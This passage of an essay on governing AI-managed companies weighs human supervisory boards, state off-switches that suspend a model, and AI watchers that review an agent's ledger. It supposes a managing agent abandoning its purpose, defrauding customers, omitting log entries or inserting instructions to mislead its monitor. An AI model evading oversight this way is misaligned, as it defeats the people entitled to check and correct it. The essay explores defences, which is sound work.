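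Competition might also favour companies that break the law. It rewards companies that keep their resources, and those will be the law-abiding ones only if courts catch enough of the rest. If moving assets to a sister company usually worked, the survivors might be the companies that were best at it. Two A-corps could also share a goal, and fining one would do little harm to that goal if the other kept pursuing it. Human ownership helps here because a regulator could at least see that Maya owned both.

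The owner's rights conflict somewhat with the agent's incentives. If Maya could withdraw all the company's money whenever she liked, the agent would have less reason to save it for its own goals, but if she could not, she would lack one of the main powers of an owner. In either case, because the A-corp requires a human owner, it would replace ownerless companies rather than make them accountable.

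### A human tier or an off-switch

A two-tier company would separate an AI manager from the people who supervise it. In German public companies, a management board runs the business and a supervisory board appoints its members, can dismiss them for good cause, can inspect the books and represents the company in disputes with them. Nobody can sit on both boards. Current law requires the members of both boards to be human, but a legislature could let an AI do the management board's work and keep the supervisory board for people.

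Maya's supervisory board could then stop the agent from trading cryptocurrency even if the trading was legal and profitable. Shareholders elect at least part of a German supervisory board, so an entity without owners would need another way to choose its board. The members could appoint their own successors, as the boards of Danish foundations usually do. The Danish evidence suggests that people can do this job well without a financial stake.

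*Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* argues that AI managers could create economic value, but would allow them only in private firms that are not corporations, partly because corporations matter more to society. This restriction would limit the damage any one AI manager could do. But it would also direct AI managers towards LLCs, where founders can remove more of the internal checks than in a corporation.

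Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, see less need for a new structure. They mainly argue that even an AI with human-like rights could lawfully have a mandatory off-switch. They treat the problem as "already solved" for AI-run corporations, because governments can dissolve the corporations they create.

Dissolving Maya's company would not switch off her agent. Judges are also reluctant to dissolve companies, as the National Rifle Association case showed. California cannot dissolve a company formed in the Marshall Islands, though it can act against what the company does in California.

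The off-switch that Alexander and Simon propose for AI systems with rights would be more useful here. It would suspend the system reversibly and save its current state and its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They argue this would be enough in almost every situation where safety was at stake. A judge could suspend Maya's agent on weaker evidence than dissolution requires, because the agent could resume work if the complaint proved unfounded. The saved copy would also preserve the evidence of why the agent bought the cryptocurrency.

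A supervisory board and a state off-switch would deal with different failures. The state would have grounds to suspend an agent that was defrauding customers. It would usually have no grounds to act if the agent had lawfully abandoned translation, and only someone with authority inside the entity, such as the board, could object to that.

### Could an AI be the enforcer?

If Oscar cannot read 20,000 entries a day, Maya might prefer an AI that can. The AI could not be the enforcer in its own name, because it is not a legal person, and judges seem unlikely to recognise it as one on their own initiative. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* cites a 2021 survey of American court decisions that found little agreement on when to extend legal personality. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, expects other legislatures to debate bans on AI personhood like those in Idaho and Utah.

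A company run by software could hold the post instead. Maya could form Watchdog LLC, put a second AI in charge of it and appoint Watchdog as enforcer. Delaware's section 3556 appears to allow this. Under the STAR law, a judge might doubt that Watchdog was fit to be the only enforcer if it relied on software for every decision.

An AI watcher would be valuable because it can read everything quickly, whereas token holders ignore proposals partly because reading them takes time. Suppose two of the day's 20,000 entries are breaches, and the watcher catches 95% of breaches but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would usually flag both breaches, along with about 200 other entries, and Oscar could check them all in under two hours.

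The 95% figure would mean little if the watcher had the same blind spots as the managing agent. A copy of the same model might also approve keeping spare cash in cryptocurrency. Maya should use a model from another developer, although models trained on similar data can make similar mistakes. The managing agent should not choose the watcher, pay its bills or control what it reads. Otherwise the agent could leave entries out of the log or insert text that the watcher would treat as instructions. The watcher would also need its own connection to the bank.

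Alexander and Simon suggest that a trusted AI system could carry out safety reviews. Their example is Scientist AI, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's design for a system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. Such a system would have less reason to side with the managing agent, but a human would still have to decide whether to trust it, and decide again whenever its developer changed it.

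If Watchdog missed the $600,000 loss, Harbour could in theory sue it for neglecting its duty. But Harbour would have little reason to, because it is less likely to be sued itself if Watchdog does its job poorly, and Watchdog might have no money to pay damages. Appointing a third AI to supervise Watchdog would raise the same questions about that AI.

Maya would do better to keep Oscar as enforcer and give him the second AI as an assistant. Oscar would decide whether to sue, and could lose his savings or his reputation if he ignored a theft. He could test the assistant by planting false breaches in the records and counting how many it caught, although the agent might commit breaches he would never think to plant. He would also have to read some of the entries the assistant had not flagged, because otherwise he could not know what it had missed.
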